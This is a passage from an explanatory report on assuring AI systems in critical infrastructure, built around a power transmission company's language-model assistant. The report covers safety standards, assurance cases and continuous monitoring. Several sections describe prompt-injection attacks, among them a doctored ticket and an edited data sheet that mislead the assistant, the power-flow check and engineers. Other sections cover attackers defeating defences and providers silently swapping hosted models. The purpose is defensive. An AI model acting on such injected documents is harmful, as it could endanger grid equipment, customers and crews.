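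TR 5469 helps engineers decide how much of this evidence a particular use needs. It classifies AI by what the AI does in relation to a safety function, with usage levels from A1 to D, and separately by how far existing methods can verify it.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the transmission company |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | A model disconnects an overheating transformer |
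| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A model checks a relay for defects |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop a safety-related system | A language model helps write relay software |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A model's advice changes how often the relay has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, with enough separation to have no effect on it | A model predicts next year's maintenance budget |

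Engineers can develop and review class I technology using existing functional-safety standards alone. Class II requires additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for class III. Both of the company's models would be hard to place in class I or II if they performed a safety function themselves. At level D the class hardly matters, because only the conventional safety function has to be shown to meet the standards.

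*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a system designed for level D. If hydrogen leaks while a ship is refuelling, two models estimate the leak rate and forecast where the gas will spread, with a margin of uncertainty, so that control-room staff can act early. If the gas reaches the concentration at which it can burn, a conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves without using the forecast. The researchers knew of no public data from inside a ship, so they tested the models on releases in an open-ended channel. The accuracy figures are therefore preliminary, but the safety argument doesn't depend on them.

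Their use of level D is debatable, though. If a forecast wrongly showed the gas clearing, staff might wait, and the shutdown would then have to act more often. The shutdown would be as reliable as before, but level C seems to describe such a forecast better.

TR 5469 has no requirements that an assessor could use to pass or fail a product. ISO and IEC are preparing a three-part successor, TS 22440. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* will contain the requirements, and Parts 2 and 3 will cover guidance and examples. BSI, the British standards body, describes TS 22440 as applying to all types of AI, with details on machine learning and some general discussion of how security threats affect safety. Flehmig and colleagues still described it as a committee draft in October 2026, so no vendor can yet truthfully claim to meet the finished specification.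 The comment period on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* had closed in April.

### What nuclear regulators have said

The Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) point out in their joint paper *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that engineers can't yet calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. The system's integrity may therefore have to come from its architecture, for example from conventional components that limit what the AI can output.

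The regulators sort uses by how much harm a failure could do and how much autonomy the AI has. An AI that helps to maintain safety systems can cause serious harm, but people have time to check its output. An AI that optimises a protection system may leave them no time, so either it must work or something more robust must catch the failure. This distinction applies to different uses of the company's assistant, even though the software is identical. People can properly check a switching plan for next week's maintenance, but may only glance at the same plan during a blackout.

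The paper gives the example of an AI system that helps reactor staff make decisions in the control room. No standard covers it specifically, so a regulator could reasonably expect the operator to collect the existing standards for control rooms and safety software, find the gaps that AI creates, and fill them with conventional systems or additional AI-specific checks. The regulators suggest that a robot that spares workers from handling radioactive material might be worthwhile even if it sometimes fails, provided the safety benefit clearly outweighs the risk. But they expect that for some uses the consequences of failure would be "so high that it would be very challenging to justify" AI.

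The 2024 paper is not formal guidance, and approval by one of the three regulators wouldn't bind the others. NRC, the US regulator, has since planned its sixth AI workshop around regulatory and technical considerations, according to its *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*, and still features the paper in its account of its international work. The three regulators do not appear to have replaced the paper with binding requirements for AI in safety functions.

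### Should a language model make safety decisions?

CISA and its partners say a language model "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, and there is a good case for banning this use outright. A temperature limit or a Buchholz relay is cheap and well understood, and engineers can calculate its failure rate. Replacing either with a language model would add the risks of hallucination and prompt injection to a function that already works. A ban is also easier to enforce than case-by-case judgement. Vendors add features gradually, as EPRI did when aLLarMa began to suggest actions, and each addition can look too small to need a new safety assessment.

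The rule is much less clear when a person makes the final decision on the model's advice. It could also exclude AI from tasks that conventional technology does poorly. Flehmig and colleagues mention images, which a conventional safety controller may not be able to process reliably.

Other engineers would allow the model wherever an independent conventional function limits the harm, as in the runtime-assurance designs described earlier. Nobody would then have to prove anything about the model's failure rate. If a model caused one dangerous situation a year and an independent shutdown failed once in 1,000 demands, an accident would happen about once in 1,000 years, however strange the model's errors were.

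That argument depends on how independent the shutdown is and which hazards it covers. One falsified temperature sensor can defeat both the company's model and its fixed limit. Some hazards also have no automatic backstop. If a switching plan energises a line while a crew is working on it, the protection equipment may not disconnect the line until somebody has been hurt, so the crew relies on earthing the line and on strict work permits.

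A third view is that regulators should allow AI in safety functions on the basis of new kinds of evidence. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring how often an agent takes an unsafe action, whether it waits for confirmation before a risky step, and whether a person can interrupt it. The most persuasive argument for this view is that the existing alternative is often a person, and people are unreliable. HSE assumes that, even in a well-designed system, staff typically fail to take the correct action on one demand in ten, and on at least one in 100 with exceptional care. Testers could show that a model fails less than one time in ten with only 29 independent demands, if it made no errors.

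But the new measures have the same limits as the old ones. An unsafe-action rate is also a proportion of test cases, so correlated tests, attackers and updates undermine it. Copies of a model at ten companies could also all make the same mistake on the same afternoon, which is unlikely with human staff.

For infrastructure monitoring, the independent conventional function currently has the best support, because it is the only one of these approaches for which engineers already know how to produce the evidence. The prohibition is sensible for language models inside the safety function. If new evidence eventually justifies an exception, it will probably be for a narrow time-series model first, since its outputs are numbers and software can test it against thousands of faults.

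### How advice reaches a safety function

A model's advice can increase risk even if the model isn't connected to any protective device. The nuclear regulators give the example of an AI system that analyses maintenance data on a power station's turbine and recommends less maintenance. This software would not be classed as a safety system, but following its advice makes the turbine trip more often. Each trip can shut down the reactor, so the reactor's safety systems have to act more often.

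The effect on the transmission company could be larger than it looks. Suppose that its transformers develop two serious faults a year, and that staff catch nine out of ten before the automatic protection has to act. The protection then faces 0.2 demands a year. If it fails once in 100 demands, a transformer is left unprotected about once in 500 years. Now suppose that staff come to trust the model, look at the temperature trends less often, and catch only half of the faults. The protection faces one demand a year and fails about once in 100 years. The risk has risen fivefold, although the protection equipment hasn't changed and the model has never sent a command. (These figures are invented, but HSE does expect designers to consider how failures in non-safety systems raise the demand on safety systems.)

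The assistant can have the same effect by repeating the false note about a sensor fault. The nuclear regulators warn that people who find an AI system usually right may stop monitoring it and so no longer be an effective backup. IEC's list of possible safety-related systems includes decision-support tools whose errors affect safety, so the assistant may still fall under IEC 61508 even if it is called advisory.

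HSE treats an alarm system, including the people who respond to it, as safety-related if a company claims that it fails on fewer than one demand in ten. If the time-series model detects 95% of serious faults and staff respond correctly to 90% of its alarms, the combined system works 85.5% of the time and fails on about one demand in seven. Even with a perfect model, it would fail on one demand in ten because of staff errors. The company therefore can't use the model to justify a weaker relay or fewer inspections. To do so, it would have to treat the alarm as a safety function at SIL 1 or 2, make it independent of the ordinary control system, and give staff a simple written response to each alarm.

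## How is the evidence put together into an assurance case?

By now the transmission company has network drawings, test reports, certificates and a few calculated failure rates. None of these alone establishes that staff can safely use the assistant in the control room, so an assurance case arranges them into an argument that other people can follow and dispute.

Engineers call an assurance case a safety case when its claim concerns physical harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and notes that security cases have historically been a separate field. The company needs to combine the two, because an edited manual is a security problem that becomes a safety problem once somebody opens the wrong breaker.

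### Claims, arguments and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is a trustworthy record, such as a test report. An argument is an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose the company claims that its power-flow check blocks any switching plan that would overload a line, and the evidence is a report in which the check blocked all 500 unsafe test plans. In the argument, the company has to explain why 500 plans are enough, why they resemble the plans the assistant could draft, and why the check's grid model matches the real grid. Authors sometimes leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published case for an advanced AI model in which the claim that the system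 poses no risk of novel cyberattacks is followed directly by evidence, with no argument linking the two.

An assumption is something the case relies on without proving it, such as that the company's log-in system works. A defeater is a reason a claim might be false. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, which may not hold if there is unexpected turbulence higher up. A defeater can also concern the evidence (the 500 test plans used outdated line ratings) or the reasoning (none of the plans resembled an emergency). The team writing the case can respond to a defeater by providing new evidence, changing the design, narrowing the claim, or recording the problem as a remaining risk.

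Goal structuring notation (GSN) is a way of drawing the argument as a diagram. A rectangle at the top holds the main claim, or goal. Below it, a parallelogram gives the strategy, such as "consider each route from a document to a breaker", and arrows lead from there to smaller goals. Each branch ends in a circle that names the evidence. Rounded boxes at the side give context, such as the model version, and ovals contain assumptions and justifications. A small diamond under a goal marks an unfinished argument. The diagram makes missing support easy to spot, but it doesn't show whether the tests behind the evidence were good.

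### The York method

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the University of York's six-stage method for building a safety case alongside the model. Several of its examples involve a car that has to recognise pedestrians.

In the first stage, scoping, engineers decide which of the whole car's safety requirements the learned component has to meet. A conventional backup or an attentive driver can reduce what the model must achieve alone. In the second stage, they make these requirements measurable. For example, "identify pedestrians near the crossing" becomes a position error of at most five pixels and an accuracy of at least 0.93, in a defined range of lighting and for any pose of the pedestrian.

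In the third stage, data management, developers have to show that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and justify any gaps. There are always some gaps, because the number of possible conditions is so large. Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 combinations of sign, time of day, weather and obstruction for a system that recognises 43 road signs. In the fourth stage, model learning, developers train candidate models, test them on held-back data and log their choices.

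In the fifth stage, verification, people who are sufficiently independent of the developers must try to break the chosen model, using data the developers have never seen. Mathematical proofs can also serve as evidence here. The sixth stage, deployment, covers tests in the complete system and continued monitoring of the assumptions. For example, if the developers assumed daylight, the car has to measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it gets dark.

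Engineers finish each stage by filling in a ready-made GSN pattern. This takes a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, reports that the method produces 34 pieces of evidence. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends the method to models that learn by trial and error.

The company can carry out only four of these stages as written. It can't do data management or model learning for either of its models, because the providers have the training data and the development logs. However, the company holds the documents that the assistant's software retrieves, and the answers depend heavily on them. It can apply the third stage to these documents by checking that every transformer type has a manual, that the limits in it match the manufacturer's, and that old tickets don't crowd out recent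 ones. In place of a training log, the vendor can record its own choices, such as the model version, the standing instructions, the tools and the search settings.

The time-series model has no document collection, so its case has to rely more on tests on the company's own fault records. Scoping can help with both models, because the case depends less on how somebody else trained a model if the company relies more on a conventional safeguard. Verification becomes harder once the company sends its test questions to a hosted model, because the provider may then have a copy of them. The company should therefore hold some questions back for testing later versions.

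### What the provider knows and the operator doesn't

Providers often publish a system card with a new model, which reports its capabilities, safety test results and known weaknesses. The card can help the company choose between models, but it describes the general model, not the company's installation. The contract can also require the provider to announce new versions, give access for testing and report faults. Even with both documents, the company usually can't inspect the training data or confirm that the model it is using is the one it tested. Thapa and colleagues call this a "visibility gap" between researchers, who often assume that they can inspect a model and everything it depends on, and operators, who rely on components that vendors control.

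A hosted service may be running a different model from the one the customer chose. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies on the security of hosted language models, cites an audit of nine commercial services in mid-2024. The services offered versions of Meta's Llama models at 31 access points, and 11 of these gave outputs that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. A provider can cause such a difference by, for example, compressing a model to save money, and a customer who reads one answer at a time won't notice.

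The auditors used a test that a customer can run without the provider's help. It sends the same questions to the hosted model and to a reference copy, then compares the two sets of answers. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the hosted model isn't the reference model. With an average of ten answers per question, the test's median detection rate across a range of alterations was 77.4%. One test would miss an alteration with that detection rate about 23% of the time, while three tests with fresh answers would all miss it only about 1% of the time (0.226³). Repeated testing also produces more false alarms.

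For a closed model, the company has no reference copy and can only compare today's answers with earlier ones. This comparison can show that the model has changed, but not whether the first version was the one promised. It also can't show whether the change matters for switching plans, so the company has to repeat its own tests of the assistant. None of these tests is likely to find a backdoor.

Stronger methods exist, but Zhou and colleagues found that customers could not use any of the ten cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider unless that provider cooperated. Some would add little overhead. For example, a protected mode on NVIDIA's Hopper chips slows most language-model queries by less than 7%, and a provider that gives customers access to it can let them verify what is running. A large operator could require this in its contract, though a small water utility probably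 couldn't.

A company that runs an open model on its own server can solve the identity problem by checking the file's fingerprint, and it can also inspect the model's internals. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a scanner that examines a model's internal signals for signs that someone has altered its safety training. The paper recommends the scanner for quick screening but warns against relying on it alone. Some kinds of modification escape it, so a model that passes still needs behavioural tests.

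So the company can learn a good deal from its own tests about how the assistant handles ordinary questions, much less about rare or deliberately hidden behaviour, and almost nothing about how the provider trained the model.

### Cases for frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable models, have also taken up safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. One common argument, called inability, is that tests show the model can't cause the harm in question, such as a novel cyberattack.

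The transmission company can't use that argument, because the assistant is clearly capable of drafting a dangerous switching plan. The company's case has to rest on control, meaning the permissions, checks and people that stop a bad plan from causing harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked example that combines both arguments. Many of the listed defeaters would invalidate a case based on inability alone, but they weaken the example less because it relies heavily on control mechanisms.

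Feakins and colleagues object that many assurance cases for frontier models begin too late, because developers finish a model, test it and then argue from the results that it is safe to release. They point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in testing. The company bought finished models and can't influence their training, but it chose the data diode, the short list of tools and the power-flow check before connecting anything. Those decisions belong in the case as evidence.

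Often there is also no agreed right answer to test against. CSIRO's Lee and colleagues say a common way around this is to argue that the AI is no worse than the people or software already doing the job. The company could compare the assistant's switching plans with its engineers' plans. This is reasonable if somebody has measured how often the engineers make mistakes, but existing practice may never have been formally assessed either.

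### A case for the assistant

The top claim for the transmission company's assistant is that no single manipulated document (a ticket, manual or vendor notice) can lead to an unsafe switching action. An action is unsafe if it overloads equipment, cuts off customers unnecessarily or energises a line that people are working on.

This wording does not cover the false note about a sensor fault, because that note persuades staff to do nothing. The company covers it under a separate claim, supported by the rule that keeps an alarm open until a second sensor or an inspection confirms the fault. The case should mention this next to the top claim, or a reader could easily think the case covers every doctored ticket.

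| Sub-claim | Evidence | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The assistant can't operate equipment or change the data used by the power-flow check | Network drawings, permission lists, failed attempts by testers to do either | A later update that adds a tool or connection |
| 2. A single document seldom changes a switching plan | Tests with 300 doctored documents on the installed version | Attackers who keep rewriting their text |
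| 3. The check blocks every plan that would break the grid's operating limits | Unsafe test plans, comparison of calculated and measured power flows | Wrong line ratings |
| 4. The work-permit procedure stops every plan that would endanger a crew | Permit records, drills with deliberately unsafe plans | Staff who are short of time |

The top claim holds only if sub-claims 1, 3 and 4 are true. The argument is designed not to depend on sub-claim 2, which only reduces how often a bad plan reaches the check and the permit procedure. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which persistent attackers got past all twelve defences they tried, most of which had looked nearly perfect in their developers' own tests.

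The company can strengthen sub-claim 2 with a design called RobustRAG, in which the model answers from each retrieved passage separately and the software combines the answers. A limited number of corrupted passages provably can't change the result. If five tickets describe the same transformer and one is false, the four accurate ones outvote it. But the ticket about last week's repair may be the only record of that repair, so no other document can outvote it. An attacker with a contractor's password can also edit five tickets almost as easily as one, so the software should count all the text from one account as a single source.

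A more serious defeater for sub-claim 3 is that the manipulated document might also supply the line ratings that the check uses. Suppose the vendor set up the check to import ratings from equipment data sheets in the assistant's document collection. An attacker edits one sheet to raise a line's rating from 800 to 1,000 amperes. The assistant then drafts a plan that would put 950 amperes on the line. The check approves the plan because 950 is below 1,000, and an engineer who looks up the rating finds the same false number.

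One document has now misled the assistant, the check and the engineer, even though the assistant never had permission to change the check's data and the check passed all its tests. In Rafy's simulation, rating errors of this size also let many unsafe actions pass the power-flow check.

The company therefore has to give the power-flow check a source of data that the attacker can't reach through the same document. The check's software doesn't need to be improved. The company stops the automatic import, keeps the ratings in a separate database and requires two engineers to approve every change against the original commissioning records. It also adds a test to the evidence, in which somebody alters each type of document in turn and looks for any change in the check's inputs.

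### Testing the case against plant conditions

Thapa and colleagues propose five criteria for judging whether an AI security measure will be useful in a working plant: time from detection to containment, explainability, adversarial robustness, supply-chain risk and incident response. The first depends largely on staff and the fallback. Applying each of the other four shows a gap in the company's case.

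Explainability means helping staff decide whether to trust a recommendation, escalate it, override it or fall back on another method. The table doesn't show what staff see when a plan arrives. The screen should list the documents behind the plan, who last edited them and when, and which grid limits the plan comes closest to breaking. A contractor's edit from the night before would then stand out. The assistant's account of its reasoning would be less useful, because a doctored ticket can influence it too.

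For adversarial robustness, Thapa and colleagues want evidence that the system stays acceptably safe when several attacks and operating problems occur together. The company's tests change only one document at a time. An attacker could, within the same hour, alter a ticket and falsify the current readings that the power-flow check uses. A line could then be overloaded even though the top claim, which covers only a single manipulated document, would still be true. The company needs an exercise that combines these attacks and, if the power-flow check fails that exercise, separate measurements on the most important lines.

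The company's signed manuals and fixed model versions meet part of the supply-chain criterion, but the company must also be able to withdraw a suspect file quickly. Deleting a manual from the collection may leave its text in the search index. A drill would test this by having the vendor recall a manual and testers then ask questions that only that manual could answer.

The case is weakest on incident response, because all four sub-claims are about prevention. Responders need to preserve and isolate the prompts, outputs, retrieved documents and tool permissions involved in a failure, as well as the model itself. After finding one bad switching plan, the company should be able to find every other plan that drew on the same document. The case needs a fifth sub-claim that the company can do this within a set time, supported by a timed exercise.

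### When staff use other tools

All this evidence concerns the approved assistant, but staff may be using other AI tools. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior staff at 27 Australian communications, energy and water operators between December 2025 and April 2026. All but one of the organisations reported unapproved use of AI, and one participant estimated that 80% to 90% of people were doing it. Staff mostly used public chatbots for drafting, research and coding, but some had uploaded engineering drawings.

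The researchers call the result "assurance erosion", a growing mismatch between the assumptions behind an organisation's controls and how people work. They say it happens when staff send data to outside services, when approved products gain AI features that nobody has assessed, and when technically skilled employees build their own tools. Some interviewees complained about vendors that switch on features or, in one person's words, "change the model whenever they want".

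Each of these could make the company's case wrong without anyone editing it. Suppose an engineer in a hurry pastes an alarm and a doctored ticket into a public chatbot, which suggests opening breaker 12, and the engineer enters the command in SCADA. Every sub-claim about the approved assistant may still be true, but the plan never went through the power-flow check, and a single manipulated document has led to an unsafe action. A vendor update that lets the assistant edit equipment records would make the first sub-claim false.

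The interviews contain no such incident. Participants reported no safety-critical use and no unapproved agents, and described the known data leaks as fairly minor. However, the participants were senior people who could report only what they knew of, and Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues acknowledge that the interviews may have missed very local habits.

Blocking public chatbots would help only up to a point, since staff can photograph a screen with their own phones. Several interviewees feared that a ban would move the activity out of sight. Many organisations instead offered an approved tool, which reduced unapproved use but didn't end it. The company can make its case less dependent on staff obedience by requiring the power-flow check for every switching plan, including those that engineers write themselves, so that it matters much less where a plan came from. The company should also watch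 for a sudden fall in questions to the approved assistant, because staff may have found another they prefer.

### Cases written to confirm what people want

In September 2006, a fire on a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review of 2009 found that the people who prepared it had missed the relevant dangers. They missed them largely because everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with decades of successful flying was safe, so the safety case recorded a conclusion they had already reached.

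This is the main criticism of the method, and it applies easily to AI. A vendor writes a case to sell a product, and an operator may write one after it has spent the money. Either can choose the 300 doctored documents that the assistant is likely to resist. Feakins and colleagues call such rubber-stamping "paper safety". They also cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper case collects evidence about risks throughout development, so its writers can't just assemble favourable results at the end.

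The most obvious remedy is to have independent reviewers challenge the case. CSIRO's Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited outsiders check whether a case is complete and its evidence authentic. For the assistant, the reviewers should choose their own doctored documents and be allowed to attack the installed system. They would still face the provider gap, because they can't inspect the training data either unless the provider agrees.

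Another remedy is to record each doubt about the assurance case, known as a defeater, on a standard card. Gohar and colleagues designed such a card from a review of 46 publications. It lists who raised the doubt and their expertise, which part of the system it affects, the answer given, the remaining risk and what should reopen the question. Rejected objections stay on record, so a later reviewer can dispute the reasons for rejecting them. The researchers have tried the cards on only two example systems, and a determined author could fill them with easy objections. But reviewers could at least notice if an obvious problem, such as the shared line ratings, had no card.

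A complete list of defeaters will include some that nobody can resolve. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* gives a worked example in which one open entry is that continued use of agents may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways. The paper rates this entry as high and adds that more evidence or better arguments can't settle it. The transmission company has the same problem, since nobody knows how carefully its engineers will read switching plans after five years of mostly good ones. Listing this doubt gives the company a reason to repeat its drills, without making the case fail.

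The authors can also state how confident they are. Suppose they put the chance that each of sub-claims 1, 3 and 4 is false at 5%. The chance that at least one is false is then at most

5% + 5% + 5% = 15%

This limit holds even if the doubts are related, as they were when several safeguards relied on the same misleading data sheet. Three sub-claims that each look quite solid can therefore leave considerable doubt about the top claim, even before allowing for routes missing from the case, such as the public chatbot. The percentages are judgements, and an author who wants approval can slant them as easily as any other part of the case. But a reviewer can ask why the doubt about line ratings is 5% rather than 20%, whereas a statement that the risk is acceptable is harder to question.

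## How is risk reassessed while the system runs?

The transmission company's estimate of 5% doubt about its line ratings described the plant on the day the estimate was made. A year later, engineers have replaced two lines, the vendor has released three versions of the assistant, and contractors have added several thousand tickets. In a continuous assessment, each change prompts a review of the parts of the assurance case that depend on it, without waiting for the annual review. The annual review remains as a backstop for changes that nobody noticed.

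Engineers can reassess risk continuously without rerunning every test every day. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes giving each piece of evidence an owner, a review date and a list of the components it depends on. The evidence counts until the date arrives or one of those components changes. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has validated the scheme, but most of it is sensible record-keeping that a company could start in a spreadsheet.

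### Triggers, owners and decisions

A trigger is an event that obliges a named person to look at the risk again and make a decision. The company's list might look like this (the thresholds are invented):

| Trigger | Example | Owner | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model update | The provider changes how the time-series model estimates *σ* | Model engineer | Keep the old version until the new one passes the company's tests |
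| Prompt or tool change | The vendor rewrites the assistant's standing instructions | Manager of the assistant | Repeat the test with 300 doctored documents, or refuse the change |
| New data source | Somebody adds another vendor's manuals to the collection | Document manager | Admit them, or hold them back until engineers check the limits |
| Plant change | A crew replaces a transformer's cooling pumps | Equipment engineer | Ignore that transformer's score until the model has enough new history |
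| New attack technique | Researchers publish a way past the vendor's text filter | Security team | Try it on a test copy, and switch off drafting if it works |
| Incident | A plan that would have endangered a crew passes the power-flow check | Head of operations | Stop switching suggestions that day and trace the cause |
| Failed indicator | The scoring model raises over 20 false alarms a day for three days | Control-room manager | Investigate, or return to the fixed limits |
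| Review date | Twelve months have passed since the last full review | Risk manager | Renew, restrict or withdraw permission to use the system |

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, adds new laws, standards and safety mechanisms to the usual triggers for reassessing risk. These additions rarely need a response within hours.

The company will probably overlook changes to the plant most often. A crew that replaces a pump has no reason to think about a forecasting model, and the model engineer may never hear about the pump. Adding a question to the work-order form ("Does this change what a sensor normally reads?") would help more than another monitoring tool.

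### Changing a model without losing the evidence

Srivastava suggests a default response to each change, depending on its size and on how heavily the evidence relies on the component.

| Size of the change | Peripheral component | Relevant component | Critical component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | No effect | No effect | Review |
| Minor | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Major | Review | Retest | Invalid |

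"Review" means that a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means that somebody must repeat the test before the evidence can support any new decision, and that the evidence supports the existing permission only until a deadline. If the evidence is invalid, the claim it supported becomes unresolved again. When nobody has listed what a piece of evidence depends on, any change larger than a patch leads to a retest.

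The weak point of Srivastava's scheme is that the provider could understate the size of a change. It might describe the update that raised *σ* from 2°C to 2.5°C as a patch with "improved uncertainty estimates", and a busy reviewer could approve it on that description. The company should therefore grade each change by its effect on the company's own tests. The scheme also doesn't model a long series of patches that together amount to a major change, so the company needs its own limit, such as a retest after every fifth patch.

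CSIRO's Lee and colleagues recommend comparing the new version with the old one, keeping a way to roll back, and linking dated test results to earlier versions. The comparison is most informative when engineers make it case by case. Suppose the company replays 200 recorded and simulated faults through both versions of the time-series model, and the results differ on nine. The new version misses eight faults that the old one caught and catches one that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, each difference would be like a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least this bad for the new version would be

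(9 + 1) / 2⁹ ≈ 2%

Comparing the new version with the old one can reveal a problem that the provider's headline figure doesn't show, because the average forecast error may improve in the same update. If the new version passes, it can score live readings for a few weeks without raising alarms while the old version continues to handle them. Rolling back is harder with a hosted model because the provider eventually retires old versions, so the contract's notice period has to be long enough to test a replacement.

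*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes applying the same principle to certificates. Under this "live certification", a certificate would list the model version and safety settings it depends on, and the certifier would flag or downgrade it when one of them changed materially. The vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate had no such condition and stayed valid after the *σ* update.

### Signals that need no correct answers

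The company can monitor several things without knowing whether each alarm or answer was right. The simplest is whether the inputs have changed. For example, an engineer can compare a transformer's oil temperatures this week with those from last July by calculating the share of readings below each temperature in both periods. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two shares at any temperature. If 60% of readings were below 70°C in July and only 45% are this week, the gap is at least 15 percentage points.

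When each sample contains a week of readings (10,080), the textbook test flags a gap of just two points. The test also assumes that readings are independent, but an oil temperature hardly changes from one minute to the next. Any hot week will therefore trigger the test unless the company compares the readings with a period of similar load and weather.

Even a real shift in the inputs may do no harm. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) reports results for a model that classifies people's incomes. The inputs from Washington, DC and from South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate, which was 17.1% in California, fell to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. Errors can also rise when the inputs don't change. If engineers renumber the breakers in a substation, staff will ask the assistant the same questions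 as before and get answers that are now wrong.

Comparing a sensor's reading with a physical calculation or a spare sensor comes closer to measuring harm. Engineers can calculate a transformer's expected oil temperature from its load and the outside air temperature. When the cooling pump fails slowly, the time-series model follows the trend and its score stays low, but the calculated temperature might be 78°C while the sensor reads 87°C. Someone still has to investigate whether the sensor, the formula or the transformer is at fault. Similarly, the power-flow software checks every switching plan the assistant drafts. If the share it blocks rises from the usual 2% to 6%, engineers can tell that something has changed without reviewing any answers themselves.

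Small, lasting differences are easy to miss one day at a time. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds them up:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − 0.5)

Here *z*ₜ is the day's average difference between the measured and calculated temperatures, minus its normal average and divided by its normal day-to-day spread. The alarm limit for *S* is 5. On normal days *z* averages zero, so *S* keeps falling back to zero. If a clogged cooler raises the average of *z* to 1, *S* grows by about 0.5 a day and reaches the limit in about ten days. An alarm set to trigger on the first day with *z* above 3 would take 44 days on average. If the days are independent, the chart raises a false alarm about once every two and a half years. That rate is excellent for one transformer, but 400 transformers would produce about three false alarms a week.

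A fixed test set helps detect changes to the model itself. Every Monday, software asks the assistant the same 200 questions with known answers. A sudden drop in correct answers suggests that the provider has replaced the model or that someone has edited its instructions. The test can't reveal a change in the plant, because its questions and answers stay the same until an engineer updates them.

### A test that allows constant checking

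None of these signals directly measures how often the assistant is wrong. To measure that, an engineer has to review a random sample of its answers. The company wants to know as soon as the error rate rises, so it has to test repeatedly, and repeating an ordinary statistical test makes a false alarm more likely. If the company tested a new batch every day with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

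A sequential test controls the false-alarm rate over the whole monitoring period, however often operators check the results. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) develops one for deployed models. The method first calculates an upper bound on the model's error rate under the original conditions. It then updates a lower bound on the error rate in operation after each reviewed case, or after each batch when reviews arrive late. The alarm sounds only when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a preset tolerance, so a harmless shift in the inputs should not trigger it. The method doesn't assume that the data stay stable after deployment.

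In a simpler version, suppose the company accepts an error rate of 1% for the assistant's answers and wants to detect a rise to 3%. The evidence for a rise starts at 1, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 100. A wrong answer is three times as likely at the higher rate, so each one multiplies the evidence by 0.03/0.01 = 3. Each correct answer multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98.

While the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

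0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 0.03 + 0.97 = 1

The evidence then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It doesn't grow on average, and the chance that a stake of 1 ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, uses the general rule that raising an alarm when the evidence reaches 1/*α* keeps the probability of any false alarm across all rounds at or below *α*.

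If the true rate is 3%, the evidence grows. Its logarithm rises on average by

0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132

per reviewed case. It has to rise by ln 100, or about 4.61, so the alarm takes roughly 4.61/0.0132 ≈ 350 cases. About ten of these will be errors.

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the delay in tests of this kind depends heavily on the size of the change. With the same multipliers, the test needs about 130 cases to detect a true error rate of 5% and about 2,300 to detect a rate of 2%. Below 1.8%, the evidence shrinks on average, so the test will probably never raise the alarm, even if the assistant's error rate is almost twice what the company accepted.

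The test is also slow to detect a decline if the assistant works well for a long time first. After 1,000 cases at the accepted rate, the evidence has typically shrunk to about 0.0001, and it would take some 700 cases at the higher rate to get back to 1. One of Cao's detectors avoids this by raising the evidence to 1 before each new case if it has fallen lower. This is again a CUSUM chart, with evidence in place of temperature differences. However, a test that keeps restarting will eventually raise a false alarm, in this example after about 15,000 cases on average, or two years at 20 reviews a day.

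### Why reviewed cases run short

Suppose the assistant gives 200 answers a day and an engineer needs ten minutes to review each one. How long it takes to review 350 answers then depends on how much of the engineers' time the company will pay for.

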